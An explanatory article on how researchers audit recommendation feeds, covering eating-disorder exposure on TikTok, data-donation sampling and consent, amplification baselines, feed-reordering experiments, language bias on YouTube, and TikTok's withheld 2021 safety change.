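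The team's survey comparison used a sample of 103 donors, which appears to overlap with this one. Of the 103, 42 reported a current eating disorder diagnosis, 12 suspected they had an eating disorder, and 49 had no history of one.

The feeds may differ because TikTok infers that a user is ill and selects videos accordingly. Another possibility is that people with eating disorders watch dieting videos for longer, and the system responds as it would to anyone who did so. The small difference in likes doesn't rule out the second explanation, because people can watch a video repeatedly without liking it. In Zannettou and colleagues' data, donors at first liked only about 6% of the videos from accounts they didn't follow. The Melbourne review favours passive signals such as watch time as the explanation, but it infers this from the pattern of likes.

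Test accounts provide evidence that behaviour is enough to change what a platform recommends. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok, varied its accounts' initial searches, some seeking help and some expressing distress, and how the accounts responded to mental health videos. On the first day after the search, all of them received similar amounts of this content. After that, their behaviour had more influence than the search. Accounts that avoided mental health videos received far fewer of them, but still received some potentially harmful ones. None of the accounts reflected a real illness, although a system could still have inferred one from their behaviour.

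There is also some evidence that people with symptoms watch differently. The Melbourne review describes a study that followed 252 female undergraduates for nine weeks. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive dieting. However, the analysis did not separate changes within each person from differences between people.

The system may also respond more strongly to some topics than to others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’* (2025) reports a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos from nearly 900 American TikTok users. For each mental health video a user had seen, the Post compared the number of such videos among the previous 50 and the next 50. It then separated the videos users had watched at least 90% of from those they had skipped. On average, it took 2.2 skips to undo the effect of one full viewing,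 compared with 1.3 for videos about cats or politics.

The difference is larger than it may sound. Suppose a user either watches or skips each video, and the effects simply add up. Let w be the fraction of a topic's videos that the user watches in full, and k the number of skips that cancel one full viewing. The amount of the topic in the feed stays constant when

w = (1 − w) / k, which gives w = 1 / (1 + k)

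This break-even point is 1 / 3.2 = 31% for mental health and 1 / 2.3 = 43% for cats. Someone who watches 40% of the videos on both topics would therefore be shown more and more mental health videos and fewer and fewer cat videos. If an illness raises the share of mental health videos that a person watches from 25% to 40%, it moves them past the break-even point for that topic, even if TikTok treats everyone alike.

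TikTok called the newspaper's method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the recommendation system works. The analysis has a weakness that the company didn't specify in its reply. Users chose what to watch, so someone having a bad week might watch a whole video about anxiety and also search for more, and those searches could account for part of the rise. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the newspaper on related research, suggested that a topic may become sticky because users want it only some of the time.

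The most plausible explanation is therefore that people with eating disorders watch some videos differently, and the system turns that difference into a much larger difference in what they are shown. TikTok wouldn't need to identify an illness for this to happen, but outsiders can't rule out that it does because they can't see the traits the system infers. The distinction matters for remedies because a ban on using inferred health data would stop deliberate targeting but wouldn't affect a system that only follows watch time.

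Researchers could test the two explanations by matching donors with and without an eating disorder who had watched their first few dieting videos for the same length of time. If their feeds still diverged, watch time on those videos could not be the only cause. Experiments that reorder people's feeds can separate the causes more directly.

*Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), also from the Melbourne team, examined how much explicitly harmful content people with eating disorders receive, using one month of data from 42 people with a diagnosis. The team identified videos by hashtag and excluded the quarter that carried both recovery tags and tags promoting eating disorders.

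| Per donor, in one month | Mean | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All videos | 5,871 | 4,202 | 16,911 |
| Recovery videos | 139 | 67 | 750 |
| Videos promoting eating disorders | 39 | 13.5 | 157 |
| Share promoting eating disorders | 1.2% | 0.3% | 20.2% |

The 1.2% is the average of the donors' individual shares. Dividing 39 by 5,871 gives only 0.7%, because the share was higher for some people who watched relatively little. Most of these feeds were far less extreme than those of the test accounts that ended in rabbit holes, but one donor's share reached 20%. The count misses videos without a telling hashtag and excludes ordinary dieting videos.

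Donors who received more recovery videos also received more videos promoting eating disorders. The correlation was 0.91, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and it was still 0.81 after the researchers accounted for total use. They also examined 250 posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained something that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as calorie counts or before-and-after pictures. Someone who watches recovery videos to get better may therefore give the system much the same signal as someone looking for dieting tips. The study did not examine which kind of video came first.

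The study found no link between exposure and the severity of symptoms, but it could easily have missed one. With 42 people, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.41 and only a 9% chance of detecting one of 0.1.

*A Study of Tiktok Use*, a notice from Australia's National Eating Disorders Collaboration, describes the team's next study, which involves 28 daily surveys and six monthly uploads from people with a current diagnosis, between August 2025 and August 2026. The repeated uploads could show whether a feed changes before or after the symptoms do. Another research review, *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, suggests collecting data from people who are new to TikTok, which would show how the feed develops before the system has much data about them.

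### Why a random sample finds too few people

If 1% of users have a condition, 1,000 randomly chosen donors will include about ten people with it, though the number could easily be anywhere from 4 to 16. If five of those ten have a feed full of harmful videos, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users with the condition who have such a feed runs from 19% to 81%. Yap and colleagues' study of British adolescents, one of the larger donation studies with this age group, collected 125 TikTok files. If 1% of donors had the condition, about one of those files would come from a person with it.

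The other 990 donors barely help a comparison between ill and healthy users. If exposure shares vary between people by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

10 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For 10 ill and 990 healthy donors, this gives 3.2 points. For 42 ill and 49 healthy donors, as in the Melbourne team's sample, it gives 2.1 points. A targeted sample of 91 people therefore allows a more precise comparison between the two groups than a random sample of 1,000.

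A random sample would need about 4,200 donors to include 42 who are ill. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 survey participants to donate their TikTok data. Of these, 430 signed up, but 203 never came back, which leaves at most 227 donors, or 14% of those invited. At that rate, researchers would have to invite about 29,000 people to get 4,200 donors. The study attributes the dropouts mainly to worries about privacy, but the wait for TikTok's file may have contributed.

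Researchers therefore recruit where they expect to find people with the condition. The Melbourne team advertised through the Butterfly Foundation, an Australian eating disorder charity, and among psychology students. *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, a British interview study of young people's experiences with eating disorder content, recruited through the charities Beat and First Steps.

### Who donates

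People who find a study through a charity may differ from others with the same illness. They know they have a problem and may already watch recovery videos, which went together with videos promoting eating disorders in the Melbourne data. About three-quarters of the donors with a diagnosis had anorexia, and 88% of the full sample were women, so the results offer little evidence about men or binge eating. Psychology students may not be typical controls. If they watch many mental health videos for their studies, the gap between the groups could look smaller than it is.

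Bias also arises if people's feeds affect whether they donate. Suppose 20 of every 100 users with an eating disorder have a feed full of harmful videos. If 30% of these users donate because they are worried about what they see, but only 10% of the others do, 6 people with such a feed and 8 without one will donate. The estimated share with such a feed would then be 43% instead of 20%. Shame could have the opposite effect. The Melbourne team reduced the problem by advertising "a study of TikTok use" without revealing its hypotheses.

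The Washington Post's sample was more exposed to this bias because the newspaper compiled it from readers' submissions, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’*. Self-selection would badly distort an estimate of how many Americans have feeds full of mental health videos. It matters less for the comparison between 2.2 and 1.3 skips, since both figures come from the same group of readers.

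The people the app has harmed most may be missing from the data altogether. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder told the Post that she had temporarily stopped using TikTok because it was making her symptoms worse. A study that recruited only active users at that time would have missed her. Two of the 23 children in Revealing Reality's study deleted TikTok between recruitment and data collection.

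Payment attracts donors but creates a different bias. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their adverts at adults in the United States, yet 52% of their donors were in Africa, where the researchers suspect the payments were worth more. They also caught 31 attempts to get paid again by resubmitting the same or nearly the same file.

Published donation rates also need careful reading, because they depend on which participants are counted. Yap and colleagues report that 78.9% of their participants donated Instagram data (150 files) and 65.8% donated TikTok data (125 files). These percentages match the file counts only if the total is the 190 people who completed the final questionnaire. Of the 358 adolescents who consented and completed the first survey, 42% donated Instagram data and 35% donated TikTok data.

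### Consent, other people's data and health inferences

Revealing Reality obtained consent from both the child and a parent. Yap and colleagues required a parent's consent only for participants under 16, who made up about 16% of their sample of 13- to 18-year-olds. They think the extra step discouraged younger teenagers from signing up. In an audit of self-harm or eating disorder content, requiring parental consent could bias the sample as well as shrink it, because teenagers who hide their illness from their parents are unlikely to ask them to approve a study about it.

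Consent also has to be informed, but some teenagers in Yap and colleagues' focus groups thought that data donation meant handing over their passwords. The researchers recommend a short information sheet, a demonstration, a chance to ask questions and a test of whether the participant has understood. They also did not tie payment to the amount of data donated, so that nobody would feel pressured to share more.

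Download files contain information about people who never agreed to take part, such as friends who sent messages. Filtering on the donor's device can remove the messages, but removing names doesn't make the rest anonymous. Zannettou and colleagues warned donors that a search for a relative's small sports team could identify them. Yap and colleagues' ethics board was similarly concerned that a link to a little-known video the donor had liked might identify the donor. The team therefore excluded data that someone could publicly link to an individual. Researchers auditing exposure are less able to exclude such data, because they need the list of videos as evidence.

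The files can also reveal a person's mental health, sexuality or political beliefs, often without the donor realising it. Studies like the Melbourne comparison add to this risk: if people with eating disorders have distinctive feeds, a viewing history can serve as evidence of a diagnosis. It would often be wrong. Suppose a pattern appears in the feeds of 80% of users with a condition and 5% of everyone else, and 1% of users have the condition. Then the probability that a user with the pattern is ill is

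(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 14%

An employer or insurer who obtained the histories and relied on the pattern would wrongly label six healthy people for every person with the condition, and would also expose that person's illness.

The safest design sends the researchers only totals, such as 39 videos promoting eating disorders out of 5,871. Port, the open-source program that Yap and colleagues used, can extract such predefined measures on the donor's device. But this limits the calculations to those that can run in a web browser, and nobody can later recount the videos under a different definition of harm. Keeping the full histories would allow a recount but leave researchers with sensitive records to protect. Zannettou and colleagues promised to delete theirs within three years of the project's end.

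## Separating the algorithm's effect from the user's choices

Donated histories indicate that people with eating disorders receive more dieting videos than others, but they do not show how much of the difference comes from the ranking system. A feed full of dieting videos reflects what creators posted, what the system ranked highly and what the user chose to watch. Each set of recommendations also affects the next, because the system learns from what the user watches.

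An invented example shows the difficulty. A new user's feed starts with 2% dieting videos. The user finishes 60% of the dieting videos and 50% of all others, which is only a slight preference. After each session, the system gives the next feed the same mix as the videos the user finished:

next share = 0.6 × share / (0.6 × share + 0.5 × (1 − share))

The share reaches 11% after ten sessions and 44% after twenty. It would stay at 2% if the system ignored what the user finished, or if the user had no preference. The whole 42-point rise depends on both the system and the user, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed. An auditor can still ask what would happen if the ranking changed and the user kept behaving the same way.

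### How the baseline decides the answer

Amplification compares a feed with some alternative to it:

amplification = exposure share in the ranked feed / exposure share under the baseline

Suppose that 6% of the videos in a girl's feed are about dieting. The result then depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Dieting videos | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available on the platform (the inventory) | 1% | 6 |
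| A chronological feed of the accounts she follows | 2% | 3 |
| The videos she picks for herself, for example by searching | 8% | 0.75 |

A campaign group could report that the platform amplifies dieting content sixfold for this girl, and the company could reply that it shows her a quarter less than she chooses for herself. Both figures would be correct because they use different baselines. The inventory baseline shows how far the feed concentrates dieting videos on her. The chronological baseline shows what she would see if she switched the ranking off, and her own viewing shows whether the feed goes beyond what she looks for.

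None of these is neutral. *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) points out that a chronological feed rewards accounts that post often, has no defence against spam and can contain more borderline content than a ranked one. On YouTube, a chronological list of every new video would be useless. On TikTok, Zannettou and colleagues' donors mostly watched accounts they did not follow, so a feed restricted to followed accounts would be a different product. The inventory is hard to use because outsiders can't see all of it.

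When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the chronological version as a holdout group, which provided an unusually good baseline. On most platforms, researchers have to simulate the baseline, so their results depend on assumptions about how users would behave.

*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) uses people's own histories as the baseline for testing simple recommenders on data about films and fan fiction with content warnings, such as those for blood and gore. A personalised recommender suggested fewer works with warnings than the users' histories contained. In the film data, a list of the most popular films, the same for everyone, contained more of them than the histories did. By this measure, personalisation reduced exposure to sensitive material.

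A feed can be very bad even when its amplification ratio is below 1. If a woman with anorexia picks dieting videos 60% of the time and they make up 45% of her feed, amplification is 0.75, the same as for the girl with 6%. An audit should therefore always publish the exposure share next to the ratio.

In *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani propose measuring how distribution changes from one algorithm to another while user behaviour stays constant. They admit that this is difficult, because a new algorithm also changes how people behave. In some experiments, users took three to six months to adapt. Creators adapt too. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers posted more sensational stories about crime. Auditors who measure amplification therefore have to state the period they cover, because the effect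 after a week may differ from the effect after a year.

### Test accounts that copy a real user

An ordinary test account has no tastes of its own, so an auditor can't compare its feed with what it would have chosen. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, solved this by giving test accounts the histories of real people. They proceeded as follows:

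1. They took a sequence of 120 YouTube videos that a real person had watched, from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen records.
2. Four accounts watched the first 60 of these videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about each account.
3. One account went on to watch the real person's next 60 videos. The other three followed fixed rules. One always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage.
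4. The researchers scored the political slant of each video by its channel and compared the accounts.

They defined a user's preference as a difference:

preference = slant of the user's own videos − slant of the videos an account reached by following recommendations

A positive value means that the real person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The researchers did this for 125 histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 from a far-right group, and repeated it for most of them. Far-right histories made up 1.12% of their full sample, so a random selection of 125 would have included one or two.

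The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the user's partisanship. When the account follows the top sidebar recommendation, the gap estimated from the fitted model is roughly one standard deviation (the typical spread of slant between videos) for a user whose first 60 videos were half far-right and half centrist.

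In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to a moderate user's videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar after about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, people's own preferences have mainly determined what they watch.

This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube leads passive viewers towards political extremes, but weaker evidence about where the users' preferences came from. The real users had picked their videos from a site full of recommendations, so if YouTube had introduced someone to far-right channels a year earlier, the method would attribute that taste to the user rather than to the algorithm. The accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers could not rule out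 that a slower experiment would give a different result.

There are several reasons to doubt that the finding carries over to self-harm or dieting videos:

- YouTube said that its 2019 changes had cut the watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The moderating effect may come from this deliberate demotion, which a platform may not have applied to lawful dieting videos.
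- On YouTube, a user can ignore the sidebar and search for something else. On TikTok the next video simply appears, and the main choice is how long to watch it, so using the app and following its recommendations are nearly the same thing.
- Topics differ. The Washington Post's analysis found that mental health videos took more skips to get rid of than videos about cats or politics.
- A committed partisan probably approves of what they watch. Someone with an eating disorder may watch videos that they wish they could stop watching, so their viewing is a poor guide to what they want.

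*PersonaAct* applies a similar idea to short videos. It trained simulated users on real users' recorded behaviour and found that recommendations narrowed considerably as the simulated users interacted with them. This contrasts with the YouTube result, although a narrower feed isn't necessarily more extreme.

### Comparing two feeds for the same person

Another approach is to compare what two rankings would show the same real users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets of each person's ranked timeline while the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. Because both timelines belonged to the same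 person at the same moment, differences between people could not explain the results.

| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Sadness the reader felt | +0.09 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
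| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

The last two rows suggest that people don't always want more of what they choose to spend time on. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, yet these participants valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological one. The ranked timeline did slightly better across all tweets, though, so the result doesn't show that ranking generally works against users' wishes.

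*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to examine why some accounts gained reach. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked timelines, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Twitter had verified it and whether Elon Musk had replied to it or shared its posts. The ranking may therefore have promoted accounts for their agitating posts and Musk's attention rather than for their politics.

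A chronological feed is also a flawed baseline, because switching to it may not undo the effects of earlier ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Switching users from the chronological to the ranked feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching users from the ranked to the chronological feed had no significant effect on their views.

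The likely explanation is that the ranked feed had changed whom people followed. Users whom the researchers switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see after switching back. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. However, the two groups had originally chosen different feeds, so unmeasured personality differences may also have contributed.

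In the dieting example, suppose the ranked feed has led the girl to follow dieting creators, raising the share of dieting content in her chronological feed from 2% to 3.2%. Amplification then falls from 6 / 2 = 3 to 6 / 3.2 = 1.9, although her ranked feed is the same. The more the system has influenced whom she follows, the less amplification an auditor will find. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own comparison.

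*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen to political leaders' audiences on X without ranking. In the model, engagement falls on average but spreads more evenly over the leaders users already follow. The simulated chronological feed shows people only leaders they have retweeted before, so the model takes those relationships as given and can't show how ranking helped to form them.

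### Reordering real feeds

The comparisons so far mostly concern what a feed contains. To learn how a type of content affects people, researchers can change how much of it those people see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X, without the company's help, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model to detect hostility to political opponents and support for undemocratic practices. The extension then reordered the feed before displaying it, which took about three seconds on first loading.

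The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, including three days without changes, and 1,256 people completed it. In one part, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for a randomly chosen half of the participants, which cut their exposure by 91%. They became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). In the other part, the extension inserted hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%, and participants became 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8).

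The feed also affected mood. In short surveys shown in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported similar increases. The survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on emotions, so these changes were probably short-lived.

Random assignment gave the two groups the same tastes on average, so taste can't explain the difference between them. But the experiment tested a ranking that researchers had designed, not X's own. This helps explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between the parties when they switched X's whole ranking on or off. That switch changed thousands of things at once, whereas the extension removed nearly all of one kind of post.

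*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger experiment, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. For example, one ranking moved constructive posts up, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the rankings had no detectable effect on well-being.

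Gauthier and colleagues didn't find an effect on well-being either. These results are weak evidence about people with depression or an eating disorder, because both experiments measured averages among adults, most of whom didn't have such a condition. If a new ranking improved the well-being of 1% of users by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average would rise by 0.005 standard deviations, far too little for either experiment to detect.

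The extensions also worked only in desktop browsers. Nobody could ethically add self-harm videos to a depressed teenager's feed to see what happens, but researchers could remove such videos from some volunteers' feeds and leave other feeds unchanged. That would test whether less exposure helps, which is also more useful to know than what added exposure does.

### The dispute over user demand

Some researchers think users' exposure to problematic content results mostly from their own choices. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call popular accounts of algorithmic manipulation overstated and want more attention to why people seek out such content. They say that closing Parler, a right-wing social network, barely changed how much conspiracy content people consumed overall, because users found it elsewhere. In a simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, extreme items have little appeal for most users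 even when a system recommends them, which may explain such results.

According to Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), an internal Meta study found that teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram saw more posts with prominent body parts, judgements of body types or disordered eating. Such posts made up 10.5% of what 223 of these teenagers saw, compared with 3.3% for those who reported no such feelings, according to 段 (Duan), who covered the same document for the Taiwanese site cnyes. Meta's researchers stressed that this was only a correlation and that some teenagers might have looked for the posts themselves.

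Even if users chose a kind of content at first, the ranking could still have multiplied how much of it they saw. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook modelled a recommender and a user whose tastes drift slightly towards whatever it shows them, in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (2021). The process never settled down in their model. A slight initial preference for one kind of content led the system to recommend more and more of it, even if that content was rare on the platform. The effect was stronger when the system stuck closely to the highest-scoring items and weaker when it left more to chance. This theoretical result depends on the assumption that tastes drift.

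Some experimental evidence supports the idea that ranking amplifies small changes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 recommendations. Total use rose by about 2% in the campaign week, and night-time use rose by nearly 15%. According to the paper, the recommender itself adapted to the intervention. A stable preference for videos can't explain an increase that followed such a small change to the feed.

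The European Commission sees the feedback loop between what users watch and what TikTok recommends as the problem. In early November 2026 it issued preliminary findings that TikTok had breached the DSA by failing to assess and reduce the risk of rabbit holes. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission wrote that when someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss or body image, the system treats this as "positive signs of interest" and recommends more. TikTok disputes the findings. In Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026), a Commission official says the investigation addresses a business model built mainly on engagement.

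The two sides are partly answering different questions. Evidence that users would have watched as much without the recommender counts against calling it a cause. But the recommender can still be a cause when users started the loop, because it can turn a slight interest into a feed full of dieting videos, as in the example where 2% became 44%. A system that keeps supplying a compulsion on request contributes to the result even if it never made the first suggestion. Whether a particular girl would have found as many videos by searching is an empirical question that the YouTube experiments can't settle.

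The duty to protect children depends even less on whether the user or the algorithm started the pattern. A shop that sells vodka to a fourteen-year-old can't defend itself by proving that the child asked for it. If a user has told a platform that she is 13, her interest in self-harm videos is a reason for more caution. This argument seems right for content that the platform's own rules forbid. It is less clear for lawful videos about dieting or sadness, because a teenager may be looking for advice or company, and a strict filter could block both.

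The user's choices still matter when deciding on a remedy. A girl who lingered on one fasting video and then received hundreds would probably benefit from a ranking that responds less to watch time. A girl who searches for such videos every evening would still find them with that change, so she may need changes to the search results, or help from a person.

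## Bias, manipulation and what outside audits cannot establish

Some critics accuse platforms of bias or manipulation as well as amplification. They call a feed biased if it systematically treats comparable users or posts differently, and manipulative if they think someone at the company arranged the difference on purpose. Test accounts can often establish that a difference exists, but they rarely show what caused it. An internal TikTok document, reported by Bloomberg in August 2026, describes an experiment on millions of people that outside auditors could easily have missed.

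### Testing for bias

The cleanest test varies one attribute that the platform can see and keeps the accounts' behaviour the same, as Morosini and colleagues did with age, gender and location on X. This design doesn't suit a question such as whether a feed serves Republicans as well as Democrats, because the platform has to infer a user's party from what the account does. Auditors then give each group of accounts a different interest, apply the same viewing rule to both, and compare how far the feed follows:

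response gap = share of A shown to accounts that watch A − share of B shown to accounts that watch B

A gap of zero means the system responds to both interests in the same way. A gap of ten points is harder to interpret, because videos about A and B may differ in number, quality and audience as well as in how the system treats them.

*Empire Amplifier*, the audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, began with parents' fear that YouTube encourages their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. The researchers entered equal numbers of search terms in the two languages and recorded what YouTube recommended to accounts that browsed as children do. Research assistants at a university in Bishkek, the capital, labelled the languages in all 10,741 different videos. YouTube's search favoured Russian-language videos, especially for terms that interest children. An account that had watched a series of Kyrgyz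 cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new account that had shown no interests. Results were similar in Bishkek, where people speak both languages, and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian.

The result for cartoons looks like discrimination against Kyrgyz. It may be, but a system that favours Kyrgyz could produce the same pattern, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 30% of the videos recommended to a new account are in Kyrgyz, mostly songs and news for adults. Once the account has watched cartoons, the system chooses from children's videos, of which 5% are in Kyrgyz and 95% in Russian. It has also learned that this child likes Kyrgyz, so it makes each Kyrgyz video three times as likely to appear. The Kyrgyz share is then

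(3 × 5) / (3 × 5 + 95) = 14%

The share falls by more than half even though the ranking favours Kyrgyz threefold. The auditor would see the same fall if half of the children's videos were in Kyrgyz and the system made each about six times less likely to appear.

Aid projects, a state television channel and popular creators all post Kyrgyz cartoons, but outsiders don't know how many there are compared with Russian ones, so they can't tell whether a shortage fully explains the skew toward Russian. The researchers also found that families could reduce the proportion of Russian content by sharing a device across generations instead of giving children their own phones, which suggests that the skew depends partly on who watches what on the device. The effect on a child's language may be the same whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. More Kyrgyz cartoons would help if there is a shortage,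 but would do little if the algorithm ranks them low.

An audit can also look for the wrong bias. When the same researchers repeated their test in Algeria, a former French colony, YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran rather than videos in French. They decided they could not interpret this result without knowing what people there worried about.

### Designed, learned or supplied

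Political audits have the same difficulty. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 experiments with test accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each account first watched videos that favoured one party. The accounts then viewed about 394,000 videos in total between April and November 2024. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations in line with their party than the Democratic accounts did, while the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. The pattern appeared in all three states and came mainly from videos that attacked the other party.

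The gap persisted after the researchers accounted for likes, views, shares, comments and followers, which makes a simple popularity effect less likely. But TikTok doesn't publish how long people watch each video, which is probably its most important signal. If Democrats stop to watch attacks on Democrats more often than Republicans watch attacks on Republicans, a system that ranks videos by watch time will produce the gap without any political instruction. Adjusting for popularity can also hide a real bias, since a video that TikTok has already promoted will have more views and likes as a result.

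A skew can have several origins, and outsiders can check each of them only in part:

| Origin | What an outsider can check | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule or weight that the company chose | Whether posts that match in every visible respect still fare differently | The code, its settings and a record of who changed them and why |
| A pattern that the system learned from users | Whether the skew changes with what the accounts watch | The training data, and tests of the model with those data altered |
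| The supply of posts | How many posts of each kind a search turns up | A count of everything on the platform |

Bias and manipulation also overlap in their origins. A company may rank videos by watch time knowing that angry ones hold people's attention. That choice promotes angry videos even though nobody at the company wrote a rule favouring them. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on what the company knew and intended, and a feed contains no record of either.

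Timing gives outsiders a little more evidence. Pecher and colleagues found the opposite tilt in January 2026, which would fit a change in the news or in the ranking but not a lasting instruction to favour Republicans.

### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content. That December it announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful in large numbers. It did not disclose that it would keep the old version for about 10% of its US users, according to a letter from two senators (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026). These users, about 15 million people at the time, were a holdout group that let TikTok measure the change's effect on everyone else.

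The experiment came to light through a 14-page internal document from March 2023 that a court had sealed. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, reports that the company wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky". The test ran for up to a year. TikTok's staff wrote the document after Bloomberg Businessweek asked the company about teenagers' safety for an article about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022.

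Carville (2026) reports in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* that TikTok randomly selected his account for the experiment on 25 January 2022, less than a month before his death. Staff said the company's measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design". They called the choice of whom to leave out "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

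The staff reviewed the 7,563 videos that TikTok had served him in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but broke none of TikTok's rules, while almost 10% did break them. An auditor who counted only violations would have missed most of what made this feed alarming, which was the accumulation of permitted videos on these themes. These numbers don't show which videos affected him or how.

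In *The Headline Shook Me*, a post in a personal newsletter, nooneplannedthis reposted the text of Bloomberg's article, which gives more detail. Many of the boy's searches were about sport and comedy, but he had also looked for songs about loneliness and hopelessness by well-known musicians. The staff thought these searches had probably led the algorithm to keep recommending such material. To prevent similar cases, they recommended shrinking the holdout group to less than 1% of users and cutting the test to seven days, from between six months and a year. They noted that even the smaller group had left out at least 1.8 million US users.

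TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users", especially teenagers, and expressed sympathy for families who had lost someone. It described the 2022 test as a routine check on whether safety changes worked as intended, and said it had since refined how it runs such tests. A former leader of one of its safety teams, who had not known of the test, agreed that companies commonly run such experiments. But he thought the holdout group was far too large and that TikTok should have excluded minors and dangerous content such as suicide videos. According to The Next Web, the company did not respond directly to those points.

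The words "by design" refer to the boy's place in the holdout group, not to the choice of videos. The document is strong evidence that TikTok deliberately left millions of people without a safeguard, partly to measure engagement, but not that anyone wanted a teenager to see videos about suicide. In Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a blogger takes the release of the change to 90% of users at once as a sign that TikTok already expected it to be an improvement, because companies usually try an uncertain feature on a small group first. The blogger also gives the best case for TikTok, which is that engagement may have been only one consideration and that users with the new version probably still saw depressing videos.

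How much the safeguard helped is still not public. TikTok could calculate it by comparing the exposure shares of the two randomly chosen groups. In their letter of 19 August 2026, the senators asked for that result, the number of minors in each group, the selection criteria and every measure the company had used. Without the comparison, nobody outside the company can estimate how different Chase Nasca's feed would have been with the safeguard on, let alone whether he would have lived. Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that Bloomberg published the document itself in early September.

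### New York's claim about controls that did nothing

In October 2026 a judge unsealed further allegations in a lawsuit that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, brought against TikTok in 2024. They concern tools that users switch on themselves, including "Algo Refresh", which is meant to reset recommendations for people who want to escape unwanted or harmful content. According to Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, the state claims that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, a version that did nothing, so they wrongly believed they had reset their feeds.

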